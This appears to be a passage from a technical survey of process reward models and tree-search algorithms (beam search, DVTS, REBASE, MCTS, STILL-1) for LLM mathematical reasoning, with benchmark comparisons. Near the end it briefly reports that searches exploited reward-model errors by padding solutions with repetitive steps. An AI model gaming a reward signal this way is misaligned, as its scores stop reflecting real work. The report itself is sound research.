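A PRM produces a list of scores, and comparing two solutions requires a single number for each. Common choices are the last score, the lowest score, the product and the average. They can easily disagree, as three invented solutions show:

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.40, 0.95, 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
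| B | 0.80 four times | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.41** | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 eight times | 0.85 | **0.85** | 0.27 | **0.85** |

Ranking by the last score selects A despite its doubtful second step. The product selects B, although every step of C has a higher score, because C has more steps to multiply. The minimum and the average both select C here, but the average can stay high despite a serious error, since a ten-step solution with one fatal mistake can still average 0.9.

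The right way to combine step scores depends on what they mean. If each is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Lightman and colleagues use this product, while Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score. If the scores are values, the last one already reflects everything before it, so multiplying them counts the same risk of error repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for models trained on rollouts, and report that it did significantly better for several of them.

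The detailed results are less clear. For the public Math-Shepherd model, the last score gave 64.1 percent, the product 64.2 and the minimum 64.5. For two other public models trained in a similar way, the product beat the last score by 0.3 and 1.8 points. The theory is sound, but with scores this noisy, the alternatives are worth testing.

Multiplying step scores also biases a tree search towards shallow nodes if it compares nodes at different depths, because each extra step lowers the product. Beam search avoids this bias by comparing partial solutions with the same number of steps.

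### The reward model of STILL-1

Jiang and colleagues avoided step labels altogether because rollouts for every training step would have taken too much computation. Their reward model is generative and outcome-trained. It reads the problem and a complete solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score comes from the probabilities of the two replies, p_Y and p_N:

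score = exp(p_Y) / ( exp(p_Y) + exp(p_N) )

Since both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this formula can only give scores between about 0.27 and 0.73. It ranks solutions in nearly the same order as the usual p_Y / (p_Y + p_N), but the search adds other terms to these scores, so the narrower range gives the reward model less influence.

To score a partial solution, the policy model first completes it n times, and the search averages the scores of the rollouts τ₁, …, τₙ:

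V(s) = (1/n) · Σ R(τᵢ)

STILL-1's score for a partial solution resembles a soft label, except that the reward model R replaces the answer key. STILL-1 runs rollouts at every node while the user waits, whereas Math-Shepherd runs them only to prepare its training data.

The reward model's training data came from the policy model's own solutions. The group removed near-duplicates and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions for each problem. Balancing mattered more than removing near-duplicates. When the reward model chose among 40 solutions on MATH-OAI, accuracy was 66.6 percent with both steps, 64.0 percent without removing near-duplicates and 62.8 percent without balancing.

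The group then used active learning, similar to the selection of convincing mistakes for PRM800K. A first version of the reward model scored all the solutions, and the group trained the next version on the highest-scoring correct ones and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. In the first iteration, this raised best-of-20 accuracy to 66.4 percent, from 63.2 percent with random selection. Using the lowest-scoring correct solutions instead reduced it to 61.8 percent. Some of those solutions probably reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so labeling them "correct" would have trained the model to score bad reasoning highly. In the second iteration, the advantage over random selection shrank to 1.4 points.

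The group also compared designs. These are the best-of-20 results on MATH-OAI for three base models:

| Base model | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 64.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 70.6% | 71.2% |

Counting the tests with five and ten candidates, the generative version did better in seven of nine comparisons, mostly by margins that are small for a test of 500 problems. The choice of base model mattered much more than the choice of version. A small model specialised in mathematics beat a general model ten times its size, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama that STILL-1 uses was the weakest of the three.

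Jiang and colleagues also compared loss functions for discriminative models. With 20 candidates, cross-entropy gave 59.8 percent, and a ranking loss, which teaches the model only to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, gave 58.8 percent. They point out that a ranking loss is also less suitable for search because it does not fix the absolute scale that MCTS needs.

Finally, the group had the outcome-trained model score single steps directly, without rollouts. Keeping the best of 5, 10 or 20 candidates at each step gave accuracies of 59.8, 58.6 and 61.8 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the policy model alone. Beam search with five partial solutions reached 62.4 to 64.0 percent. The model evidently has some ability to judge steps, but adding candidates did not reliably improve accuracy. The group did not train a PRM for comparison, so the results don't show how much accuracy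 they lost by avoiding step labels.

### Reward models that write out their checks

A generative reward model can also reason about a solution before judging it. The simplest way is to prompt an existing reasoning model to check each step, but this is unreliable. *Process Reward Models That Think* reports that changing a few words of the prompt could shift the F1 score by 3 to 4 points. Some models began solving the problem instead of checking the steps, and others repeated themselves until they reached the token limit.

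In the same paper, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues fixed most of this with a small amount of training. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write checks of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 checks, with about 8,000 step labels in total, that were reasonably short and agreed with the human label on every step. They fine-tuned on these to produce ThinkPRM, then compared it with discriminative PRMs built from the same base models and trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K.

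ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher at finding errors. In beam search on MATH-500 problems, its 1.5-billion-parameter version led by about 5 percentage points, and averaging four separate checks of each solution added more than 5 points. ThinkPRM also transferred better to other subjects, leading by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 points on programming. The mathematics test had only 100 problems and the physics test only 86, so the 8-point lead in physics is about seven questions.

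ThinkPRM needed few human labels, but they still mattered. The model was substantially worse when its training checks were selected only by whether the final verdict matched the correctness of the answer, ignoring the individual steps, even though this gave it almost twice as many training examples.

ThinkPRM has two weaknesses that matter for search. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they may not separate several plausible candidates. Once it has marked one step as incorrect, it is also more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect. Writing out its checks also adds to the running time.

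### Reading the policy model's internal states

A reward model can score a partial solution from the policy model's hidden states instead of its text. Hidden states are lists of numbers that the policy model computes to represent the text so far, and they contain some information about whether the reasoning is right. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) collects the hidden state at the end of each step and feeds the sequence into a network of about 2 million parameters, which averages its results over the steps and outputs one score. The network learns from the policy model's own solutions, using only the correctness of their final answers.

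HSRM was tested on complete solutions with four sizes of the Qwen3 model and four sets of mathematics problems, choosing the best of eight solutions each time. It matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations. It nearly equalled the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM on grade-school problems, but the larger model did better on harder ones, especially AIME competition problems.

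HSRM's advantage does seem to come from the hidden states. On grade-school problems with the smallest Qwen3 model, HSRM reached 86.3 percent, while a text-only network of similar size reached 82.2 percent. That was an easy comparison, though, because the text-only network had to learn to process language from scratch. A harder test compared HSRM with the best of several simple rules, such as choosing the shortest solution or the one to which the policy model gave the highest probability. HSRM did better in 12 of 16 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two, and its largest lead was 2.4 points. Li and Zhu picked the best rule separately for each comparison after seeing the results, so a single rule chosen in advance would do worse.

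It is less certain that HSRM would work inside a tree search, which has to score solutions before they are finished. Li and Zhu also tried it on models that write a long chain of thought, and measured how often a correct solution scored higher than an incorrect one for the same problem. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 67 percent when HSRM scored the whole text and 88 percent when it scored only the final answer section after the thinking. They suggest that hidden states in the middle of the reasoning may reflect a wrong idea that the model later corrects.

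## How the search algorithms choose what to explore

The search algorithm determines which partial solutions the policy model continues and how many new steps the model writes for each. Continuing only the highest-scored one means a single mistake by the reward model can ruin the search, but continuing all of them equally uses most of the computation on poor ones. This is the trade-off between exploitation (using what looks best so far) and exploration (checking the alternatives).

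To compare the algorithms, suppose the policy model has written four possible first steps, the reward model has scored them 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the budget allows four second steps.

### Greedy search

Greedy search follows one solution from start to finish:

1. The policy model writes K candidate next steps.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The search appends the highest-scored step to the solution and discards the others.
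4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 until the solution has a final answer.

In the invented example, greedy search generates all four second steps from the first step that scored 0.8. Jiang and colleagues call this method depth-first search, but unlike classical depth-first search, it never backs up when it reaches a dead end.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, point out that greedy search would be optimal if the reward model always ranked steps by their true value and the policy model could list every possible step. Since it can't list them all, they asked how many candidates are worth writing. They treated this as a "Pandora's box" problem, in which a player pays to open each box and keeps only the best prize. If m is the best score so far, f the unknown score of the next candidate and c the cost of writing it, the policy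 model should write another candidate as long as

E[max(m, f)] − c > m

The search should continue only while the expected improvement exceeds the cost. For example, if scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected improvement would be (1 − m)²/2, where m is the best score so far. With a cost of 0.02, the search should stop once it has a candidate that scores at least 0.8. The real distribution of scores is unknown and differs from node to node, so the method estimates it from the scores seen so far.

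The stopping rule did not help. Over 23 sets of mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the matching PRM, greedy search averaged 71.6 percent with six candidates per step and 71.2 percent with twenty. The two versions of the stopping rule averaged 70.5 and 71.4 percent. More candidates give the search more chances to pick a step that the reward model scored too high, which may explain why twenty were no better than six.

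### Beam search and lookahead

Beam search protects against a bad choice by keeping several partial solutions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) gives this version, with a budget of N candidates and M continuations for each partial solution that survives:

1. The policy model writes N first steps.
2. The reward model scores each partial solution.
3. The search keeps the N/M with the highest scores and discards the rest.
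4. The policy model writes M next steps for each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are complete or it reaches a limit, which was 40 rounds in these experiments.

With N = 16 and M = 4, for example, the search keeps four partial solutions each round and generates four continuations of each. In the invented case, with N = 4 and M = 2, the steps that scored 0.8 and 0.6 get two continuations each. The paper calls M the beam width, but many others use that term for the number of partial solutions kept, so a "beam width of 4" can describe different searches.

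The same paper tests lookahead search, a version of beam search that looks further ahead before scoring each candidate. The policy model extends the candidate by up to k steps at temperature 0, and the reward model's score at the end of that extension becomes the candidate's score. This score should be a better estimate because it is based on more of the solution. But the extra steps require more computation, so the researchers count the total as N × (k + 1) samples. With the same amount of computation, lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods they tried.

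### Keeping the candidates different

Beam search can lose variety quickly. In Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush inspected the trees it produced and found that the continuations of one highly scored step could outscore all the others. Every surviving path then shares the same beginning, including any mistakes in it.

Their remedy is diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which prevents partial solutions in different parts of the tree from competing:

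1. The search divides its budget into N/M separate subtrees, and the policy model writes M first steps in each.
2. In each subtree, the search keeps only the highest-scored step.
3. The policy model writes M next steps from it, and the search again keeps the best one.
4. The search repeats step 3 until the solutions are complete or it reaches the depth limit.

DVTS is therefore greedy search run N/M times in parallel. If one of the two subtrees in the invented case contains the steps that scored 0.8 and 0.6, and the other contains those that scored 0.5 and 0.1, DVTS continues from the steps that scored 0.8 and 0.5. It drops the 0.6 step despite its higher score than the 0.5 step because it selects the best step in each subtree independently.

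Hugging Face tested beam search and DVTS on MATH-500 problems with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters. Beam search found more correct solutions when the budget N was small, and DVTS did better when N was large, mainly on easy and medium problems. With a small budget there are few subtrees, so DVTS gains little variety and gives up the chance to concentrate on the best start.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, take a less rigid approach. Their algorithm, REBASE (short for reward balanced search), gives better partial solutions more continuations without a fixed cut-off:

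1. The policy model writes N first steps, and the search sets its budget B to N.
2. A PRM scores all the nodes at the current depth.
3. The search subtracts the number of solutions that have just finished from B, and stops if B is now 0.
4. Each unfinished node j, with reward R(j), gets a share of the remaining budget: W(j) = Round( B · exp(R(j)/T) / Σₖ exp(R(k)/T) ).
5. The policy model writes W(j) next steps for each node, and the search returns to step 2.

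The formula in step 4 has the same form as the temperature formula for choosing tokens, and T plays a similar role. In the invented case, T = 0.2 gives the four first steps 2, 1, 1 and 0 continuations. At T = 1 each step gets one, and at T = 0.05 the best step gets all four. REBASE can thus behave like independent sampling when T is high and like greedy search when T is low.

The number of second steps that each algorithm writes after each first step shows the difference:

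| Algorithm | Score 0.8 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, K = 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beam search, N = 4, M = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DVTS, N = 4, M = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| REBASE, N = 4, T = 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

According to *ETS* (2025), REBASE produces more varied solutions than standard beam search and is more accurate for the same number of model calls or arithmetic operations. This is consistent with how the two methods divide the budget. Beam search gives its best and worst surviving candidates the same share of the budget and drops a candidate that scores just below the cutoff, even though a noisy reward model can't reliably distinguish that candidate from the lowest-scoring survivor.

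### Best-first search

Greedy search, beam search, DVTS and REBASE all move forward one step at a time and never reconsider a partial solution that they have dropped. Best-first search keeps every unexpanded partial solution on a list, called the frontier, and can return to any of them:

1. The search takes the highest-scored partial solution from the frontier.
2. The policy model writes K next steps for it.
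3. The reward model scores the new partial solutions, and the search adds them to the frontier.
4. The search repeats steps 1 to 3 until it reaches a complete solution.

In the invented example, the search first generates continuations of the step that scored 0.8. If they all score below 0.6, it continues from the step that scored 0.6.

Best-first search did very badly in the experiments of Cinquin and colleagues, although it seems well suited to recovering from mistakes. It averaged 46.0 percent, compared with 71.6 percent for greedy search with six candidates, and reached fewer complete solutions than the other methods. A likely reason is that it keeps switching between the beginnings of different solutions. With K = 8, each expansion removes one entry from the frontier and adds eight, so after ten expansions there are 71. The entry with the highest of 71 noisy scores is probably overrated,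 and when its continuations score lower, the search switches to the next overrated entry. It can use up its budget this way without completing a solution.

The researchers also tried a version meant to favour deeper nodes, which should reduce the jumping, but it reached only 48.1 percent. The formula in the paper multiplies the score by the maximum depth minus the node's depth, which favours shallow nodes. Unless the formula is a misprint, the experiment did not test whether favouring deeper nodes helps.

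### Monte Carlo tree search

The algorithms so far score a partial solution once. MCTS keeps revising its estimate as it learns how the continuations turn out. Each node has a value V and a visit count N, and a search consists of many rounds with four phases. In STILL-1's version, Jiang and colleagues define them as follows:

1. Selection: the search starts at the root, which contains only the question, and moves to the child with the highest value of V(child) + c · √( ln N(parent) / (1 + N(child)) ). It continues down the tree in this way until it reaches a leaf, a node without children.
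2. Expansion: if the leaf does not yet contain a final answer, the policy model writes k next steps, which become its children.
3. Simulation: the policy model writes several rollouts from each new child, and their average reward score becomes the child's value.
4. Backpropagation: every node on the path back to the root takes in the new values, with V ← ( N · V + Σ V(new children) ) / (N + k) and then N ← N + k.

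The search repeats the four phases for a fixed number of rounds or until time runs out.

The selection phase scores each child node with an upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the node's average result so far. The bonus shrinks when the search visits the node and slowly grows when it visits the node's siblings instead. The search may therefore return to a node with a mediocre average if it has visited that node only a few times.

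A round with invented numbers shows how this works. Let c be 0.5, and let the parent have 10 visits and three children:

| Child | Value | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.60 | 2 | 0.44 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.30 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

A has the highest value, but B has the highest total, so the search selects B. Suppose B is a leaf. The policy model writes three next steps for it, and rollouts from those steps return values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The new value of B is (2 × 0.60 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.48, and its visit count rises to 5. The parent now has 13 visits. In the next round the totals are 1.00 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.76 for C, so the search returns to A.

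The search can still return to B. If A's value stayed at 0.70 while it gained three visits per round, the search would select A nine times in a row and then go back to B. This ability to return is the main difference from beam search, which would have discarded B permanently once it fell behind.

### How much to explore

The constant c sets the size of the bonus. At c = 0, the search in the example would have selected A from the start and ignored B while A's value stayed above 0.60. A very large c would make the search visit all children almost equally. The right setting depends on the scale of the rewards, since a bonus of 0.4 has a large effect when values lie between 0 and 1 but very little when they lie between −50 and 0.

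Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*, argue that earlier systems often left c at a default of 1 without checking it. In their tests on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, this value was too small for the bonus to have any real effect. Tuning it raised accuracy on hard six-step puzzles from 73.7 to 79.0 percent. They add that a new dataset may need new tuning, so a value of c taken from a published system may not make the search explore properly.

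Many systems replace UCB with a rule called PUCT, which AlphaZero also used. It takes into account how probable the policy model considers each step. In the notation used here, a child's total is

V(child) + c · P(child) · √N(parent) / (1 + N(child))

where P is the probability that the policy model assigns to the step. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, chose PUCT because it concentrates exploration on steps that the policy model already considers promising. Their version also counts rollouts that are still running as visits, which allows several to run at once.

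With the extra factor, the search can select a different step in the example. If the policy model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is still 0.5, the totals are 0.84, 0.76 and 0.35, so the search selects A instead of B. PUCT is best suited to problems with many possible moves, most of them bad, as in Go. In language-model search, the policy model has already used its probabilities to write the candidates, so an unlikely step rarely enters the tree. When one does, PUCT gives it a smaller bonus, which is a drawback on problems where the right step is unusual.

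Wei and colleagues list typical PUCT constants of 1 to 4 for mathematics and logic, with 16 to 128 rollouts and trees 8 to 20 levels deep. Language-model searches are far smaller than AlphaGo-style searches, so they have fewer visits to correct a misleading early score.

Systems also differ in how they update a node's value. Averaging, as in STILL-1, lowers the score of a partial solution that has one excellent continuation among several bad ones, even though a single correct solution is enough. Taking the maximum avoids this, but then one overrated continuation can inflate the whole branch's score. Wei and colleagues therefore associate the maximum with code, where test programs give reliable scores, and averages or sums with mathematics. Gao and colleagues add up the improvements along a path and subtract a small penalty for each decline and another for each node, which favours short paths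 that make steady progress. This raised accuracy by a further 2 points on the same puzzles, a gain small enough that it may not carry over to other tasks.

### How STILL-1 changes the search

Ordinary MCTS selects one child at a time from the root down, so a good leaf can remain out of reach for many rounds if its ancestors have low averages. Jiang and colleagues therefore designed a variant, MCTSG, that compares all the leaves of the tree directly. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation δ of their values and sets a threshold

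p = μ + λ · δ

The search then selects every leaf whose value is above the threshold p. For example, five leaves with values of 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70 have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. With λ = 1, p is about 0.63 and only the last leaf passes. With λ = 0, p is 0.50 and the last two pass.

MCTSG has no bonus for rarely visited nodes, which makes it closer to best-first search than to MCTS in this respect. It seems less likely to fail in the way best-first search does, because its leaf values come from rollouts. The reward model therefore only has to score complete solutions, and the search collects finished answers from the first round. The best-first search in Cinquin and colleagues' experiments relied on direct scores of unfinished text.

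STILL-1 also uses pre-expansion, which expands every node in the first layers of the tree before the normal search begins. With three children per node, two layers give 3 + 9 = 12 nodes. The first steps of a solution usually restate the problem and collect the given facts, so the reward model has little basis for choosing among them. Pre-expansion postpones the choice until the solutions have begun to differ. It also suits a GPU, because the policy model can generate all the nodes of a layer in parallel. On MATH-OAI, pre-expansion improved accuracy, and the group considered two layers the best balance between accuracy and computation.

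The rollouts provide another signal at no extra cost. By the middle of a search, the policy model has written dozens of complete solutions, and the group uses their answers as a running vote. The score of a rollout τ becomes

R⁺(τ) = (1 − α) · R(τ) + α · SC(τ)

where R(τ) is the reward model's score, SC(τ), short for self-consistency, is the share of all rollouts so far that gave the same answer as τ, and α sets the weight of the vote. If the reward model gives a rollout 0.6, and 8 of 20 rollouts agree with its answer, the blended score at α = 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

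Jiang and colleagues found that the vote was often right, especially on easier problems. It helps less when the policy model tends to repeat the same mistake, because the blend then raises the score of the common wrong answer and steers the search towards it. The vote can also outweigh the reward model, because STILL-1's reward scores have a narrow range. At α = 0.5, they can change the blended score by at most 0.23, while the vote share can change it by up to 0.5.

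Finally, STILL-1 uses a calculator program to check arithmetic. The program extracts the equations from each step, recomputes them with the mathematics library SymPy, and corrects any that are wrong. Neither the reward model nor the vote is designed to catch arithmetic errors, and an early error would spoil every rollout that continues from it.

### Going back, working in parallel and picking an answer

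The algorithms differ in which earlier decisions they can undo and in how much text the policy model can write at once:

| Algorithm | Where it can go back to | What the policy model can write together |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Nowhere | The K candidates for one node |
| Beam search and REBASE | Nowhere | The next steps of all surviving partial solutions |
| DVTS | Nowhere | The next steps in all subtrees |
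| Best-first search | Any node on the frontier | The K candidates for one node |
| MCTS | Any branch of the tree | The new children of one leaf, then all their rollouts |
| MCTSG | Any leaf of the tree | The new children of all selected leaves, then all their rollouts |

Beam search and REBASE have to wait at every level until the policy model has finished the longest candidate, because they compare all candidates before dividing the next round's budget. DVTS searches its subtrees independently, so each can proceed without waiting for the others.

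MCTS is more serial than beam search. With three children and five rollouts for each, the policy model can generate a round's 15 rollouts in parallel. But the next round can't begin until their scores have updated the values in the tree, because selection depends on those values. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which MCTS avoids unnecessary text by using the results of earlier rounds, while beam search generates more text than it needs but takes fewer serial steps. Parallel versions of MCTS relax the requirement to finish one round before starting the next.

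Greedy search ends with one solution, as does best-first search if it stops at the first complete one. Beam search and REBASE end with several. The simplest way to choose among them is to take the solution with the highest score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* instead uses a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If one solution gives the answer 12 with a score of 0.9, and two others give 15 with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the first method chooses 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15, with a total of 1.1. Wu and colleagues use both methods with REBASE.

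MCTS offers more ways to choose the final solution because its tree contains values and visit counts as well as solutions. Hao and colleagues describe three: following the highest value at each level from the root, returning the path from the round with the highest reward, and returning the path to the most visited leaf. They found that returning the highest-reward path often worked best. This method needs only one complete path with a high reward, whereas following the highest values can lead to a poor solution if an average along the way is misleading. For mathematics, where only the answer counts, they also combined the answers from different rounds.

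When MCTS chooses its final answer by vote, it can have too few finished solutions to count. Wu and colleagues found that MCTS often left many solutions unfinished, because it generates much of its text only to estimate the values of nodes. REBASE avoids this shortage by searching until all N solutions are complete, and STILL-1 avoids it by counting the answers from its rollouts as votes.

### Which algorithm does best

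Jiang and colleagues compared MCTS, MCTSG and beam search inside STILL-1 on MATH-OAI. Both forms of MCTS generated three children per expanded node, and beam search kept three partial solutions. All three algorithms estimated values from five rollouts, so they used the same kind of information. MCTSG was the most accurate, followed by MCTS and then beam search.

According to the group, beam search can't return to an earlier step, so its errors accumulate. MCTS can change course, but its broad exploration sometimes makes it slightly less accurate. MCTSG does better because it considers every leaf in the tree. On difficult problems, though, it may follow a high-valued wrong path too deep and take longer than MCTS to recover.

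This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not rule out others. The settings fix the amount of work per node but not the total. Beam search ends when its solutions are complete, while MCTS can continue for as many rounds as the user allows, so the two forms of MCTS may simply have generated more text. The experiment also covers only one pair of models and one test set.

Other comparisons show a smaller gap or none. Kim and colleagues ran both methods on MATH-500, choosing a beam size to bring beam search close to MCTS in accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MCTS scored 75.3 percent and beam search 72.9 percent. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 88.3 and 87.1 percent. MCTS also generated fewer tokens on average, which suggests that its advantage doesn't always come from generating more text. On 40 competition problems, MCTS led by 5 percentage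 points with each model, a difference of only two problems.

Across Cinquin and colleagues' 23 test sets, MCTS averaged 71.2 percent and the two versions of beam search averaged 71.8 and 71.9 percent. MCTS had a slightly better average rank among the tree searches, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers attribute its good rank to using only scores from complete solutions, which were more reliable than scores of intermediate steps. If they are right, the benefit that Jiang and colleagues attribute to going back may also come partly from rollouts, though beam search had rollouts too in the STILL-1 comparison and came last.

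Two groups found that methods with rollouts did worse once they accounted for compute. Wu and colleagues report that REBASE was more accurate than MCTS at every compute budget on MATH-500, and they attribute this to the amount of compute that rollouts use. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* questions whether exploration is useful at all when the system is answering. It argues that the random exploration in MCTS mainly helps a system learn which positions are good, and that once a trained reward model can estimate this, the search should use those estimates. The paper therefore treats lookahead search, which has no exploration bonus, as representative of MCTS.

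The value of exploration depends on how accurate the reward model is. If its scores were exact, greedy search would be enough, because there would be no reason to revisit a lower-scored branch. The less reliable the scores are, the more a search can gain from testing a second branch before committing. The same paper found signs that its searches were exploiting errors in the reward model, including solutions padded with repetitive steps. That weakens its case against exploration, because a search that relies entirely on flawed scores cannot reveal the flaw. The bonus in MCTS sends the policy model back to branches that were passed over because of an early, mistaken score, though it doesn't correct the reward model either.

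## How much accuracy search gains, and what limits it

Reported gains from tree search usually include the effects of training the policy model and of sampling more solutions. Best-of-N benefits from both without building a tree, so it is the right baseline for measuring what the tree adds. The comparison is fair only if both methods use about the same amount of computation, and many published comparisons don't ensure this.

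### How much comes from the tree

Jiang and colleagues report these accuracies for STILL-1, using 500 problems from each test set:

| Method | MATH-OAI | GSM-Hard | OlympiadBench | College Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one answer | 48.2% | 38.4% | 17.9% | 34.1% |
| Trained policy model, one answer | 58.3% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 39.0% |
| Trained policy model, best-of-100 | 69.0% | 38.8% | 30.3% | 43.0% |
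| Trained policy model, tree search | 70.8% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 44.8% |

The group reports a relative gain of 91.6 percent over the untrained model on OlympiadBench, or 16.4 percentage points. Training accounts for 1.3 of those points, best-of-100 for another 11.1 and tree search for the last 4.0. On MATH-OAI, the corresponding gains are 10.1, 10.7 and 1.8 points. The 1.8-point lead there amounts to nine of 500 problems, which could easily be chance, but tree search also led on the other three test sets, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

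The tree may not explain all of the gain either. STILL-1's search also uses a calculator and a running vote over the rollouts, whereas the best-of-100 baseline selects by reward score alone. A calculator should help most on problems with large numbers, such as those in GSM-Hard, where best-of-100 added only 0.3 points to the trained model's accuracy and tree search added a further 2.4.

The paper also gives no token count for the tree search. The group's comparison of search algorithms used three children per node and five rollouts per child. At those settings, expanding seven nodes takes 105 rollouts. Each rollout is shorter than a full solution because it starts partway through, but a search of moderate length could still have used more computation than the 100 samples it was compared with.

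In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain. Their system, developed at Microsoft Research Asia, uses MCTS with a small policy model and a process reward model. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the policy model writes Python code along with each step, and the system runs the code to check the step. Over four rounds, the group used the search to generate millions of solutions to 747,000 problems and trained both models on the results. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 58.8 to 90.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 41.4 to 86.4 percent for the smaller Phi3-mini. Guan and colleagues note that both final scores were higher than that of o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model.

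These figures compare a model before training and without search to the same model after training and with search. Cinquin and colleagues reached 88.2 percent on MATH by choosing the best of eight samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the same base model that the Qwen team had trained to solve problems. If the two test sets are comparable, training and sampling could produce most of the rise from 58.8 to 90.0 percent without any search at answering time. Search still contributed to rStar-Math by producing its training data, but this happens before a user asks a question.

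Tree search can also make a small model competitive with a large one. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, compared two sizes of Qwen2.5, and gave the smaller one a process reward model and beam search with eight candidates:

| Test set | 3B model alone | 3B model with beam search | 32B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
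| MATH-500 | 60.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5% | 30.4% | 32.7% |

The gains over the 3-billion-parameter model are large, but the table has no best-of-8 result, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required tree search. In the group's experiments, the small model was also helped by a 7-billion-parameter reward model specialised in mathematics. Arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to model size, so writing eight candidates with the small model and reading them all with the reward model takes about 8 × 3 + 8 × 7 = 80 units, compared with 32 for one solution from the large model. The two smaller models together still need less memory for their weights than the large model.

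### Small budgets and hard problems

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) matched budgets more carefully in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, counting one sampled solution as one generation and a beam search with N candidates as N generations. They tested budgets of up to 256 generations on 500 MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy model and a process reward model trained on rollouts to score the steps. The best-of-N baseline used the weighted vote.

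With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with large budgets it was often less accurate.

How much search helps depends strongly on the difficulty of the problem, which the average does not show. The researchers sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model was right. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

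On easy problems, most samples are already correct, so better selection can add little accuracy, and each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong solution to get an inflated score. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare among independent samples, and guidance during generation can make them more common. On the hardest problems, the policy model hardly ever proposes the steps a correct solution needs.

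Snell and colleagues then chose the best method for each difficulty level on one half of the problems and tested the choice on the other half. With 16 generations, this nearly matched best-of-N with 64. It worked about as well when they measured difficulty by the reward model's average score instead of the true success rate, although some of the benefit disappeared at higher numbers of generations. The fourfold reduction in generations does not count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, which is 32 times as many as the best-of-64 baseline used. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with far less compute.

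They also compared a smaller model given extra computation at answering time with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, keeping total computation equal, including pretraining. The smaller model often did better on easy and medium problems, while the larger model did better on the hardest ones. The balance depends on how much text the model will generate over its lifetime. Pretraining happens once, but search adds computation to every question, so heavy use favours the larger model.

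### Twenty-three test sets

The broadest comparison gives tree search no clear advantage. The 23 test sets of Cinquin and colleagues range from grade-school exercises to AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers compared the tree searches with best-of-8 and a majority vote, and recorded the tokens that each method generated, including text that the search later discarded:

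| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search, four partial solutions | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Greedy search, six candidates | 71.6% | 56 million |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |

Pass@8 was 79.8 percent, so on average the reward model picked a wrong answer for 7.1 percent of problems even though at least one of the eight samples was correct.

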